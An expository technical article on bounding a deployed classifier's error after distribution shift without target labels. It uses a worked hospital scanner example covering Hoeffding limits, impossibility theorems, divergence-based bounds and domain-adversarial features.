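# Bounding a deployed classifier's error on shifted data without labels

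## What has to be bounded, and from which data

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "urgent" or "routine" for a scan. Its developers measure its error on cases whose correct answers, or labels, they know. The measured error carries over to new cases only as long as they resemble the old ones, and a change that makes them differ is called distribution shift. A label-free bound is an upper limit on the classifier's error after a shift, computed from labelled old cases and unlabelled new ones. Researchers have published such bounds since the mid-2000s, but Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) point out in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* that very few of the papers report the bound's value for an actual classifier.

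An error bound is typically needed when the data have changed and labels are not available, as when a hospital replaces a scanner and monitoring software raises an alarm because the new images differ from the old. The diagnoses that would show whether the classifier still works will arrive in months, or never, and in the meantime someone has to decide whether it is still good enough to use. In the European Union, the manufacturer must carry out this kind of surveillance, as *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* notes. In the United States, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the Food and Drug Administration had a surveillance plan.

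A change of scanner can affect a classifier's performance slightly or severely. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) set a breast-cancer detector's decision threshold on one maker's scanner, then ran the detector on images from three others. They measured its performance with Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one, so 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing). The index was 0.60 and 0.64 on two of the new scanners. On the third it was 0.30, but rose to 0.65 after they realigned the model's scores with the old distribution. The third scanner's images came from Hungary and the rest from the UK, so the hardware may not be the whole explanation. Biopsy results would have exposed the problem, but they do not exist yet when the classifier processes the image.

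An alarm is evidence that the data differ, but it doesn't show whether the classifier now makes more mistakes, or how many more. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the internal representations of two chest X-ray classifiers in six ways that left every output unchanged. A monitor on the representations raised an alarm all six times. Under ordinary distortions such as blur, noise and rotation, the same monitor raised an alarm in 97% of conditions, and a monitor on the output scores did so in 52%.

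### Source, target and the ways they can differ

Source data are labelled data from the population on which the developers trained and validated the classifier. Target data come from the population it serves now; their inputs are visible and their labels are not. Write x for an input, y for its true label and h(x) for the class that the classifier assigns. The target error is the probability that h(x) differs from y for a case from the target population:

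target error = P_target( h(x) ≠ y )

Source error is the same expression with the source population in place of the target. The target error is the quantity to bound.

What anyone can infer about it depends on which parts of the joint distribution of x and y have moved.

| Name | What changes | What stays the same | Medical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | the distribution of inputs | the probability of each label given the input | a clinic starts to see older patients, and a given scan still carries the same risk |
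| Label shift | the frequencies of the classes | the distribution of inputs within each class | flu becomes more common in winter and looks as it always did |
| Subpopulation shift | the shares of known groups | the distribution within each group | emergency patients go from a fifth of cases to half |
| Concept shift | the probability of a label given the input | nothing in particular | a hospital adopts a new grading scale, so the same image gets a different diagnosis |

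Covariate, label and subpopulation shift all change the sizes of slices of the population but leave the contents of each slice the same. The slices are the classes under label shift, named groups under subpopulation shift, and individual kinds of input under covariate shift. Concept shift changes the contents of a slice. Dolin and colleagues use "concept drift" only for cases where the distribution of inputs stays the same, but concept shift here also includes cases where that distribution changes.

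Overlap, a further condition that matters throughout, holds if every kind of input that occurs in the target also occurs in the source. It fails when a classifier developed on adults is applied to children. Without overlap, the source data contain no precedent for some target cases. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) notes that nothing guarantees performance on variation that was missing from the training environment.

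A new scanner can fit different entries in the table, depending on how it changes the images. Castro and colleagues use the term acquisition shift when the same anatomy produces different images. If the new scanner produces the same kinds of images as the old one but in different proportions, covariate shift is plausible. If a harmless calcium deposit now appears with the brightness that used to indicate a tumour, the same pixels carry a different risk, which is concept shift. If the new images look like nothing in the archive, overlap fails. Several changes can also occur together. Castro and colleagues describe a prostate-cancer model developed on high-resolution scans of mostly younger men and deployed on weaker scanners, where both the image quality and the patients' ages differ.

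We cannot tell from unlabelled images which description is right. Breitholtz and Johansson assume covariate shift and overlap in their own calculations, but they call these assumptions strong and note that covariate shift "cannot be verified statistically". Any bound requires some assumption of this type, so somebody has to choose one.

### A bound is not an estimate

An estimate of target error is a best guess that may be too high or too low. A label-free bound is a number that the target error does not exceed, with a stated probability, if a stated assumption holds. Both can come from the same data, but they justify very different conclusions. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) presents an estimator for medical imaging and recommends comparing the estimated performance with the site's acceptance criteria. It adds that the result can inform safe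 deployment but does not guarantee it.

Estimates of a classifier's error on shifted data are often too low. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, compared four estimators with their own bound on 11 image benchmarks. For classifiers that were not deliberately trained to blur the difference between source and target data, the estimates were off by only 7 to 11 percentage points on average. But the true error was at or below the estimate in just 12% to 30% of cases, compared with the roughly 50% expected of an unbiased estimator. The underestimation grew as the true error grew.

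A bound's coverage is the share of shifts on which the true target error does not exceed the bound. Rosenfeld and Garg's bound reached 99% coverage in one version and 100% in another, but at the expense of tightness, which is closeness to the true error. The two versions were off by 15 and 28 points on average, respectively. High coverage is not enough to make a bound useful, since a bound of 100% always holds. A bound of 100% or more is called vacuous. Breitholtz and Johansson computed four bounds for neural networks on a digit-recognition task and an X-ray task, under conditions they had picked to be favourable. All four were vacuous until they added a refinement that uses part of the training data to tighten the result. A bound below 100% can still be too loose to inform a decision, as when a hospital can tolerate 15% error and the bound is 40%.

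A bound's stated failure probability, δ, accounts for an unlucky draw of cases but presupposes that the bound's assumption is true. Coverage is the fraction of actual shifts, including those that violate the assumption, on which the bound holds. A bound with δ = 0.05 can therefore have a coverage of 60% if its assumption fails often.

### The sampling term

Some uncertainty would remain even if the data had not shifted. A classifier that makes 400 mistakes on 5,000 cases has an observed error of 8%, but another 5,000 cases from the same hospital might have produced 380 mistakes or 420. Every bound on target error therefore includes a term for sampling variation.

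Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, treats each case as the toss of a biased coin that comes up "mistake" with probability equal to the true error. The number of mistakes k in m independent cases then follows the binomial distribution. To get an upper limit, consider every possible true error p and discard those that would make a result as good as the observed one too unlikely. The exact binomial limit is the largest p that survives:

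the largest p for which P( k or fewer mistakes in m cases, if the true error is p ) ≥ δ

With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the cases, the true error is no higher than this limit. A computer finds it at once by trying values of p. Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser limit that needs only a pocket calculator:

true error ≤ k/m + √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) )

For 400 mistakes in 5,000 cases and δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3.00. Dividing by 2 × 5,000 and taking the square root gives 0.0173, so the Hoeffding limit is 8% + 1.73% = 9.73%. The exact limit is about 8.66%. Hoeffding's margin is wider because it is the same for every error rate, although the observed rate varies less from sample to sample when mistakes are rare than when the true rate is 50%. The difference is largest near zero. If the classifier had made no mistakes in the 5,000 cases, the exact limit would be 0.06% and the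 Hoeffding limit would be 1.73%.

Hoeffding's inequality is still used in this literature because it applies to any average of independent quantities with a fixed range, and many bounds rest on averages that are not simple counts of mistakes. If the quantity runs from 0 to B instead of 0 to 1, the margin is B times as wide, so the bound becomes much looser when some cases count many times more than others. The inequality also applies to unlabelled cases. For example, the rate at which two classifiers disagree on 2,000 target inputs has a margin of 2.7 percentage points at δ = 0.05.

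A bound that needs both a source average and a target average can fail if either estimate is off by more than its margin, and the simplest remedy is to split δ between them. At 0.025 each, the margins are 1.9 points for 5,000 source cases and 3.0 points for 2,000 target cases. Halving a margin takes four times as much data. With half a million labelled source cases, the hospital would know its classifier's error on source data almost exactly, but it would still know no more about the error on target data.

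These bounds require independent cases, which Langford calls the only unverifiable assumption in his model. Medical data easily violate it. The reference set in the mammography study by Roschewitz and colleagues held 12,884 images, four from each of 3,221 cases. Four views of the same woman are not independent, so using 12,884 rather than 3,221 as the sample size in Hoeffding's formula would give a margin half as wide as it should be.

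### Why the labelled cases must be new to the classifier

The coin-toss argument holds for a classifier that was fixed before the cases came in. It fails on training cases, because training adjusts the classifier to do well on them. A program that memorises its 5,000 training cases and guesses on everything else makes no mistakes on those 5,000, so the exact formula bounds its error at 0.06%. With two equally common classes, its true error is 50%.

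Milder reuse of the hold-out cases does less damage. If a team tries 20 versions of a classifier on them and keeps the best, part of that version's score is due to luck. In Langford's treatment, the limit has to hold for all 20 versions at once, so each gets a twentieth of δ, and the Hoeffding margin in the example grows from 1.73 to 2.45 points. That correction works only if the team fixed the list of candidates before looking at the cases. Choosing a decision threshold on the hold-out data is the same kind of reuse, and so is training any auxiliary model that enters the bound. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore train their second classifier on one part of the data and evaluate the bound on another.

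### A triage classifier after a scanner change

The calculations below use an invented example. A hospital uses a classifier to sort scans into urgent and routine. It has 5,000 labelled hold-out cases from the old scanner, one per patient, none of which were used to train the classifier or choose its threshold. The classifier gets 400 of them wrong, an error of 8%. The hospital then changes the scanner, and a shift alarm goes off. It now has 2,000 unlabelled cases from the new scanner. The hospital can tolerate an error of 15%, and it accepts a failure probability δ of 0.05.

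A single error rate is a crude standard for triage. About 2% of images in the mammography test sets of Roschewitz and colleagues were positive, so a program that called every image normal would have an error of about 2% and find no cancers. A classifier can perform well overall and still do badly on one class. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes this point about prediction sets, which list several possible labels for a case. A real hospital would set a separate limit for missed urgent cases. The invented hospital counts missed urgent cases and false alarms equally to keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

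The work then runs in a fixed order.

1. Name the tolerable error: 15%. This has to come before any calculation, or the limit will tend to drift towards whatever the calculation produces.
2. Choose an assumption about how source and target are related, and write it down. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* likewise has a deployment state this relation first, because it determines whether a label-free method is justified at all.
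3. Compute the bound. Hoeffding's limit on the source error already takes up 9.73 of the 15 points, which leaves 5.27 for everything the new scanner may have done. The exact limit leaves 6.34.
4. Check whatever the available data can contradict: whether the new images have counterparts among the old, for example, and whether the cases are independent.
5. Decide. A bound at or below 15% supports keeping the classifier in service, as far as the assumption is credible. A bound above 15% does not show that the classifier has failed, since the true error may lie far below it.

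In the last step, the hospital needs evidence that the classifier is good enough, whereas an ordinary performance test needs evidence that it has become too inaccurate. Dolin and colleagues set up such a test with the starting hypothesis that performance has dropped by no more than a tolerable amount, and reject it only on sufficient evidence, so too little data would leave the classifier running. A bound computed from too little data comes out high, and the hospital has no grounds to rely on the classifier until it has more data.

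## Why no bound holds without an assumption, and how to choose one

Without an assumption about how the labels of the new scans relate to the images, the hospital can't defend any upper limit on the target error below 100%. We can prove this by imagining two versions of the hospital.

### The same data with different errors

Both versions have the same classifier, the same 5,000 labelled scans from the old scanner and the same distribution of new scans. Only the true labels of the new scans differ. In the favourable version, the classifier is right about every new scan, so the target error is 0%. In the reversed version, every new scan has the opposite label, so the target error is 100%.

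A label-free method uses the labelled old scans and the unlabelled new ones. These have the same distribution in both versions, so the method's bounds do too, even if it makes random choices. A bound with δ = 0.05 has to be at or above the true error in at least 95% of draws. In the reversed version the true error is 100%, so the bound has to be 100% in at least 95% of draws. It is then 100% equally often in the favourable version, where the classifier makes no mistakes. Estimating the error instead of bounding it has the same problem, because an estimate of 50% is 50 points off in both versions and any other estimate is further off in one of them.

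More unlabelled scans don't help. With two million, the hospital would know the distribution of images almost perfectly, but that distribution is the same in both versions.

No real scanner reverses every diagnosis, but a much smaller change could mislead the hospital. Suppose a fifth of the new scans show a faint bright speck. If the speck means what it did before, the classifier is still wrong on 8% of scans. If its meaning has reversed, the classifier is wrong on 92% of the scans that show it, and the total error is 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 92% = 24.8%. The hospital can tolerate 8% but not 24.8%, and its unlabelled data are identical in the two cases. A hundred labelled new scans would probably distinguish them, since the classifier would make about 8 mistakes in one case and about 25 in the other.

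An assumption rules out some of these possibilities. Covariate shift and overlap together leave only one possible value for the target error, as Breitholtz and Johansson note. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) gives a similar proof for the case where only the class frequencies change within each known group. Weaker assumptions leave a range of possible errors, and a bound is then the upper end of that range.

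### The impossibility theorems

Covariate shift alone rules out little. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) studied programs that learn a classifier for the target from labelled source data and unlabelled target data. They considered three assumptions: covariate shift, similar distributions of source and target inputs, and a small joint error, meaning that one classifier in a chosen family makes few mistakes on source and target combined. They proved that if only covariate shift and one of the other two are assumed, then for any learning program and any sample size, some labelling of the target satisfies both assumptions but leaves the program with an error of at least 50%, with a probability of at least one half.

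The paper's example for similar inputs uses twelve evenly spaced points on a line, numbered 0 to 11. The source consists of the odd points, all with label 0, and the target consists of the even points. Since no point belongs to both, any labelling of the even points is consistent with covariate shift. The two distributions are also similar by the paper's measure, which compares the shares of source and target cases that fall in each interval. Because odd and even points alternate, these shares never differ by more than one sixth, and the difference shrinks towards zero as the number of points grows. Yet the even points might all have label 0 or all have label 1. A classifier that is wrong on 30% of them in one case is wrong on 70% in the other, so any bound that is valid in both cases must be at least 50%.

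The example has no overlap, but adding overlap in the strict sense would not solve the problem. Ben-David and colleagues point out that the source could include the even points with some tiny probability, and a sample of realistic size would still hardly ever contain one. Overlap helps only if every kind of target case is common enough in the source to appear among the labelled data.

Similar source and target inputs, together with a small joint error, are enough to bound the target error, with or without covariate shift. But the joint error depends on the target labels, so it generally cannot be estimated without them, as Stavropoulos (2026) notes in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*.

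Another pair of examples in the 2010 paper shows what happens when a method relies on the wrong assumption. In this version, with numbers chosen for convenience, the source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. All the target inputs lie above 0.9. The classifier can only choose a cut-off, assigning 1 below it and 0 above it, and the best cut-off for the source is 0.7. If covariate shift holds, every target label is 1, so this classifier is always wrong on the target. A program that gives more weight to source cases resembling the target learns to assign 1 there and is always right. But if the target labels have changed to 0, the original classifier is always right and the reweighted one is always wrong. The training data are the same in both examples, so they can't be used to decide whether to reweight.

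### Hardness even under strong conditions

Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, kept covariate shift and added much stronger conditions. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, states one of their theorems for a finite number N of possible inputs. No input is more than twice as common in the target as in the source, so overlap holds comfortably. The program also knows a very simple family of classifiers, one of which makes no mistakes on the target. Even so, no program can reliably reach an error of at most ε with failure probability δ if the source and target samples together contain fewer cases than

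√( (1 − 2(ε + δ)) × N )

A black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values. With ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 10¹⁵ cases. Ben-David and Urner also found that most of these cases can be unlabelled in some settings, so unlabelled target data are useful once an assumption connects them to the labels.

The theorem concerns learning a new classifier, whereas the hospital has a fixed one and only wants to limit its error. That is much easier under the same conditions. If covariate shift holds and no kind of input has become more than twice as common, the classifier's mistakes cannot have become more than twice as common either:

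target error ≤ 2 × source error

The exact limit on the hospital's source error is 8.66%, so with a factor of 2 its target error would be at most 17.3%, slightly above the tolerable 15%. That factor is hard to know. Ben-David reports that learning how much more common each individual input has become may take unrealistically large target samples.

One way to reduce the amount of data needed is to assume smoothness, meaning that nearby inputs have similar labels. Each labelled case then also gives information about its neighbours. Ben-David gives a guarantee for a method that assigns each target case the label of the nearest source case. With d features and m source cases, the guarantee's sampling term shrinks in proportion to m^(−1/(d+1)). Halving this term takes 8 times as much data with two features and 2¹⁰¹ times as much with a hundred. Strict smoothness requires the classes to form well-separated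 clusters, which Ben-David considers unrealistically optimistic for natural tasks. His guarantee uses a weaker form that lets labels change abruptly where cases are rare.

### The 2026 result for prediction sets

The same obstacle affects prediction sets, which can list more labels when the true one is uncertain. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* proves this for unrestricted joint shift, where inputs and labels can both change in any way. The sets must contain the true label for a chosen share of the cases in each class. Listing every label always meets this requirement, so the question is how much larger than necessary the sets have to be.

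Suppose that the chosen share is 90% and that a fifth of the new scans come from an unfamiliar region of images. All the scans in that region are urgent in one version of the hospital, and none are in the other. In both versions, urgent scans outside the region make up another 5% of all scans. If the unfamiliar scans are urgent, they account for 80% of the urgent class, and the sets must list "urgent" for at least 87.5% of them to reach the 90% target. A label-free method cannot distinguish the versions, so it must list "urgent" just as often when none of these scans are urgent. That adds an average of 0.175 needless labels per scan.

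The proof holds even if the method is given the exact source distribution and the exact distribution of target inputs, so more unlabelled data cannot remove the limitation. In the paper's simulations, the label-free outputs were identical in all 180 pairs compared. The theorem constrains the size of prediction sets rather than bounds on an error rate, and it does not rule out methods that assume covariate shift, label shift or some other restriction.

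### When only the labels change

In all of these constructions, the unlabelled data at least come from a new population. Concept shift can also occur while the distribution of inputs stays exactly the same, in which case unlabelled data cannot reveal it. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) includes a simple case, in which the inputs are unchanged but some of the labels are randomly wrong. If a new reporting system reversed a random 10% of the hospital's labels, the classifier's measured error would rise from 8% to 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 92% = 16.4%. Because the images would be the same as before, a monitor on the inputs would detect no shift, and every label-free bound would be unchanged.

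Allowing a method to refuse does not solve this. Stavropoulos describes learning programs that may reject a task when they cannot certify a good result on the new data. Under the standard definition, the program has to accept whenever the source and target inputs have the same distribution, even if every label has reversed. Its guarantee still holds in that case, but only because it includes the joint error, which is then 100%. This makes the guarantee vacuous, and the hospital cannot detect that.

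### What each assumption claims, and what can be tested

The table lists the assumptions behind the main label-free bounds. The bounds in the last row use a critic, a second classifier trained to agree with the deployed one on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs.

| Assumption | What it links | What unlabelled data can test | What needs labels or domain knowledge | An event that breaks it |
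|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift with overlap | the classifier's error on each kind of input, before and after | whether new inputs have counterparts among the old ones | whether the same input still carries the same risk | a new disease strain makes the same shadow on a scan more dangerous |
| Label shift | the error within each class, before and after | whether some mix of the old classes reproduces the new inputs | whether each class still looks the same | a new scanner changes the appearance of every class |
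| Stable groups | the error within each known group, before and after | the new group shares, and whether inputs within each group look the same | whether the labels within each group follow the old pattern | under a new referral pattern, clinics send only their doubtful outpatients |
| Smoothness | the labels of new inputs and of old inputs close to them | how far new inputs are from old ones | how quickly labels change with distance | a new coding rule makes every nodule above 6 mm urgent, so nearly identical scans get different labels |
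| Small joint error | the source and target labels, through one classifier that fits both | nothing about the fit to target labels | whether such a classifier exists | a new scanner shows harmless deposits with the brightness that tumours used to have |
| Rich enough critic class | the rise in the classifier's error and the rise in disagreement that a critic can produce | how much disagreement the trained critics reach | whether the true labels depart from the classifier even more | a new coding rule changes the labels while the scans stay the same |

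A test on unlabelled data can contradict some of these assumptions but cannot confirm them. Under label shift, only the class frequencies change, so a classifier that flags 90% of urgent scans and 7% of routine ones must flag between 7% and 90% of all scans. Flagging only 3% of a large sample would rule out label shift, while flagging 30% would be consistent with label shift but also with many other changes.

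Assuming the wrong relation can have large consequences. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* tests a method that is valid under label shift and uses source data to set a separate threshold for each class. Its prediction sets were meant to contain the true label in 90% of cases. They did so in 94.5% of cases when an image classifier moved from sketches to realistic images, but in only 49.4% when an action-recognition classifier moved to data from a different sensor. According to the paper, one cannot tell from the source thresholds alone which outcome to expect.

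### Why overlap is partly testable and covariate shift is not

Overlap is a claim about inputs, and the hospital has inputs from both scanners. It can use half of its scans to train a program to tell old scans from new ones, then use that program to define a kind of scan that looks distinctly new. It then counts scans of this kind in the other half. If they make up 5% of the new scans and none of the 2,500 old ones, their share of the source population is probably below 0.12%, which would make them at least about 40 times more common in the new data. Overlap might still hold in the strict sense, but the hospital has no labelled scans of this kind on which to measure the classifier's performance.

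Finding no such group is weaker evidence, since rare cases may not have turned up yet. A type of patient that makes up 0.1% of new arrivals has a 14% chance of being absent from a sample of 2,000. The result also depends on which scans count as similar, because no two are identical pixel for pixel. Comparing summaries of the scans, such as a neural network's internal representations, can suggest overlap where the images have none. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) proposes a bound with a term for missing overlap, and warns that a representation that discards information can add an unobservable error.

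Checking covariate shift, by contrast, requires labels from both populations, and the hospital has none from the new one. Any set of unlabelled scans is equally likely whether or not covariate shift holds. Even with some target labels, a direct comparison would be difficult because the same image will hardly ever appear in both samples. Ben-David and colleagues observe that almost any pattern of labels is then compatible with covariate shift.

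Using the labelled source data may also require an untestable assumption. In medicine, often only patients who have a follow-up test receive a label, and those patients are not a random selection. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) estimates target error in this situation by assuming that labelled and unlabelled source patients with the same recorded features have the same distribution of outcomes. The paper lists this assumption, like covariate shift, as not directly testable. The method also requires every kind of source patient to have some chance of receiving a label, which can be partly checked using the data.

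### Choosing an assumption

Ben-David and colleagues propose that a good assumption should be one that an expert in the field can judge for plausibility, should have a precise mathematical form, and should be strong enough to yield a guarantee. In 2010, very few of the assumptions in use seemed to them to meet all three requirements. A radiologist, for example, can judge whether the same image still carries the same risk, but has much less basis for judging whether some neural network in a given family would have a joint error below 5%.

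The choice therefore naturally starts with the cause of the change. The hospital has replaced its scanner, which probably alters the appearance of both urgent and routine scans, so label shift is a poor candidate. Stable groups are also doubtful, since scans of emergency patients will look different too. Covariate shift with overlap remains a candidate if only the mix of images has changed. The hospital can test the overlap, ask the manufacturer how the new machine processes images, and check that nobody changed the grading rules at the same time.

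If several assumptions seem plausible, computing a bound from each and reporting the highest is safer than reporting the lowest. The highest bound holds with the stated probability as long as at least one of the assumptions is true. Reporting the lowest is safe only if the assumption behind that particular bound is true, and a low bound is not evidence that it is.

The hospital can also allow for a limited violation of the covariate shift assumption. Suppose it computes a bound of 11% under that assumption, but suspects that up to 3% of new scans would have been labeled differently before grading changed. Each changed label can add at most one mistake, so the bound becomes 14%. The 3% has to come from labels or from people who know how the grading works, but stating it gives them a specific number to dispute. The bound stays within the hospital's 15% limit as long as no more than 4% of labels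 have changed.

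## Divergence bounds from a family of classifiers

Similar inputs and a small joint error together limit the target error, and Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, put this limit into a formula. It needs a family H of classifiers that includes the deployed one, such as all neural networks with a given architecture. For every classifier in H,

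target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

The joint error λ is the smallest sum of source and target error that any one classifier in H can reach. The divergence measures, without using labels, how differently the classifiers in H can behave on source and target inputs.

### The proof, line by line

Let h be the deployed classifier and g the classifier in H that reaches λ. g is unknown, but the proof only requires that it exist. Let dis_S(h, g) and dis_T(h, g) be the shares of source and target inputs on which h and g disagree.

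1. If h is wrong about a target case, either g is wrong about it too or the two disagree. So target error(h) ≤ target error(g) + dis_T(h, g).
2. The rate dis_T(h, g) is at most dis_S(h, g) plus the gap between the two rates.
3. That gap is no larger than the largest gap for any pair of classifiers in H, which is half the divergence by definition. So dis_T(h, g) ≤ dis_S(h, g) + ½ × divergence.
4. If h and g disagree on a source case, at least one of them is wrong about it. So dis_S(h, g) ≤ source error(h) + source error(g).
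5. Together, these lines give target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + ½ × divergence + source error(g) + target error(g). The last two terms add up to λ.

Suppose the triage classifier is wrong on 8% of old scans, while g is wrong on 3% of old scans and 4% of new ones, so λ is 7%. The two classifiers then disagree on at most 11% of old scans. If every pair's disagreement rate differs by at most 12 points between the scanners, these two disagree on at most 23% of new scans, and the triage classifier is wrong on at most 27% of them. Its error could reach 27% only if it shared none of g's mistakes on the old scans and all of them on the new ones.

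### What the divergence maximises over

A simpler bound in the same paper compares the two populations on every possible set of inputs. That is too strict for images, because the set of the 2,000 new scans contains all of the new sample and none of the old one, even if both scanners produce the same kinds of images. Ben-David and colleagues therefore consider only sets that classifiers in H can pick out.

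| Distance | Maximises over | What it compares between source and target | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-divergence | single classifiers in H | the share of inputs that the classifier assigns to class 1 | doubled, from 0 to 2 |
| HΔH-divergence | pairs of classifiers in H | the share of inputs on which the pair disagrees | doubled, from 0 to 2 |
| Discrepancy distance | pairs of classifiers in H | the average loss between the pair's answers | not doubled |

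The bound uses the HΔH-divergence. Suppose each classifier in H flags scans brighter than its own cut-off. Two classifiers disagree on the scans between their cut-offs, so the HΔH-divergence compares the populations on intervals of brightness. If half the old scans are very dark, the other half are very bright, and all the new ones lie in between, then some interval contains every new scan and no old one, so the HΔH-divergence is 2, its maximum. The H-divergence is only 1, because it compares the populations using a single cut-off, which separates them less well.

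Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, introduced the discrepancy distance to cover other losses, such as the squared error of a numerical prediction. When the loss simply counts mistakes, it equals half the HΔH-divergence. (Some later papers drop the factor of 2 from the divergence as well, so the definition needs checking before anyone halves a published value.)

Mansour and colleagues also derived a different bound, which adds the lowest target error in H, the discrepancy distance, and two disagreement rates on source inputs. The first rate is between the deployed classifier and the best source classifier, and the second is between the best source classifier and the best target classifier. Suppose one classifier is best for both populations, with an error of 5% on each, and the hospital has deployed it. Both disagreement rates are zero, so the bound is 5% plus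 the discrepancy. The bound with λ is 15% plus the same discrepancy, because it adds a λ of 10% to the source error of 5%. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) also notes that the newer bound can be tighter in plausible scenarios. But neither bound is always lower, and both depend on target labels.

### Measuring the divergence with a domain classifier

The program that the hospital could use to test overlap, which learns to tell old scans from new ones, is a domain classifier. Ben-David and colleagues show that the best domain classifier in H gives the H-divergence of the two samples, provided that H also contains the reverse of each of its classifiers:

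2 × (1 − share of old scans taken for new − share of new scans taken for old)

Researchers call the value from a trained domain classifier the proxy A-distance, after an older name for the H-divergence. If the domain classifier is right about 90% of the scans from each scanner, the proxy distance is 2 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.1) = 1.6. Half of that is 0.80, so the bound on the triage classifier's error is at least

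0.08 + 0.80 + λ

or 88% plus λ. The two error rates have to be measured separately or on equal numbers of scans. With 5,000 old and 2,000 new scans, a program that calls every scan old is right 71% of the time and has learned nothing.

The hospital had 5.27 of its 15 points left after the Hoeffding limit on source error. Even if λ is zero, half the proxy distance uses up those points once the domain classifier is right 52.6% of the time. Scanners leave traces, such as noise patterns, that a program can easily recognise, and these increase the divergence whether or not they cause any misdiagnoses.

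The proxy distance is also only a lower bound on the divergence, while the error bound needs an upper bound. The divergence is a maximum over H, so an incomplete search can underestimate it. If a domain classifier reaches 90% accuracy, half the divergence is at least 0.80, apart from sampling error, but a better classifier might reach 95% and raise that minimum to 0.90. An accuracy of 51% may mean that the scans are almost indistinguishable or that training went badly. The proxy distance can therefore show that the error bound is too high to be useful, but not that it is low enough.

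Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that, even for linear classifiers, finding the best domain classifier is computationally intractable in general, and that the H-divergence it would give is only a lower bound on the HΔH-divergence. Breitholtz and Johansson raise the same objection for neural networks.

Even a perfect search would leave a large sampling term. For m unlabelled cases from each population, the 2009 bound adds

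4 × √( (2d ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m )

where d is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. A family with one brightness cut-off has d = 1. With 2,000 scans from each scanner and δ = 0.05, the term is already 40 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 points takes about 190,000 scans from each. Mansour and colleagues replace d with a measure of how well H can fit random labels on the actual sample, which can give a smaller term.

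The proxy distance has been more useful for comparing shifts. Ben-David and colleagues trained linear classifiers to recognise positive and negative Amazon reviews, with clothing reviews as the target and reviews of other products as sources. More distant sources led to higher target error. They do not present the distances as estimates of the error, and for books and DVDs the distance term alone was well above 50%. They also leave out λ, reasoning that one classifier could probably handle reviews of every product.

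### Why λ needs target labels

For the hospital, leaving out λ would mean assuming the answer. In the favourable version, where the triage classifier is right about every new scan, λ is at most the classifier's source error of 8%. In the reversed version, where it is wrong about every new scan, the bound still holds, so λ plus half the divergence must be at least 92%. If half the divergence is 5%, λ is at least 87% in the reversed version, even though the unlabelled data are identical in both.

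Estimating λ directly would require the target error of g. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough labelled target data to do this would not need to adapt a source classifier. Of 25 published bounds that Breitholtz and Johansson list, 22 contain a term, usually some version of λ, that cannot be estimated without target labels even under covariate shift and overlap.

Choosing a smaller family doesn't help. With fewer classifiers to choose from, the largest gap can only shrink, but the smallest joint error can only grow. If H contains nothing but the deployed classifier, the divergence is zero and λ is that classifier's source error plus its target error. The bound then reads

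target error ≤ 2 × source error + target error

which is true and useless.

### Making source and target features look alike

Many training methods try to lower the divergence by changing the features, the internal numbers that a neural network computes from an input. In domain-adversarial training, one part of the network learns features from which another part cannot tell source from target, while the classifier learns to make few mistakes on the labelled source data. This reduces the source error and the divergence, the two terms of the bound that can be estimated without target labels, but it may increase λ.

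*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which shifting the inputs raises λ from 0 to 1. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −0.5 and label 0 otherwise. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1.5 and label 0 otherwise. A classifier that assigns 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 makes no errors on either population, so λ is 0. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input spreads both populations evenly between 0 and 1, which reduces the divergence to zero. But the labels now conflict at every point, so any classifier's source and target errors add up to 100%. A classifier with no source errors therefore has a target error of 100%, even though the first two terms of its bound, source error and divergence, are zero.

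*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* proves the general pattern. Classifiers that use only the features are a subset of those that use the whole input, so restricting the family to them cannot raise the divergence or lower λ. In an example adapted from the paper, suppose that a scan is urgent exactly when it shows a shadow. In the old data, every scan has either a shadow or a printed stamp but never both. In the new data, every scan has both or neither. Half the scans in each population have a shadow and half have a stamp, so the shift doesn't change the distribution of either feature on its own. A classifier that uses the shadow is always right. One that flags scans without a stamp is right on every old scan and wrong on every new one, but the labelled old data and unlabelled new data don't show which classifier is right on the new scans.

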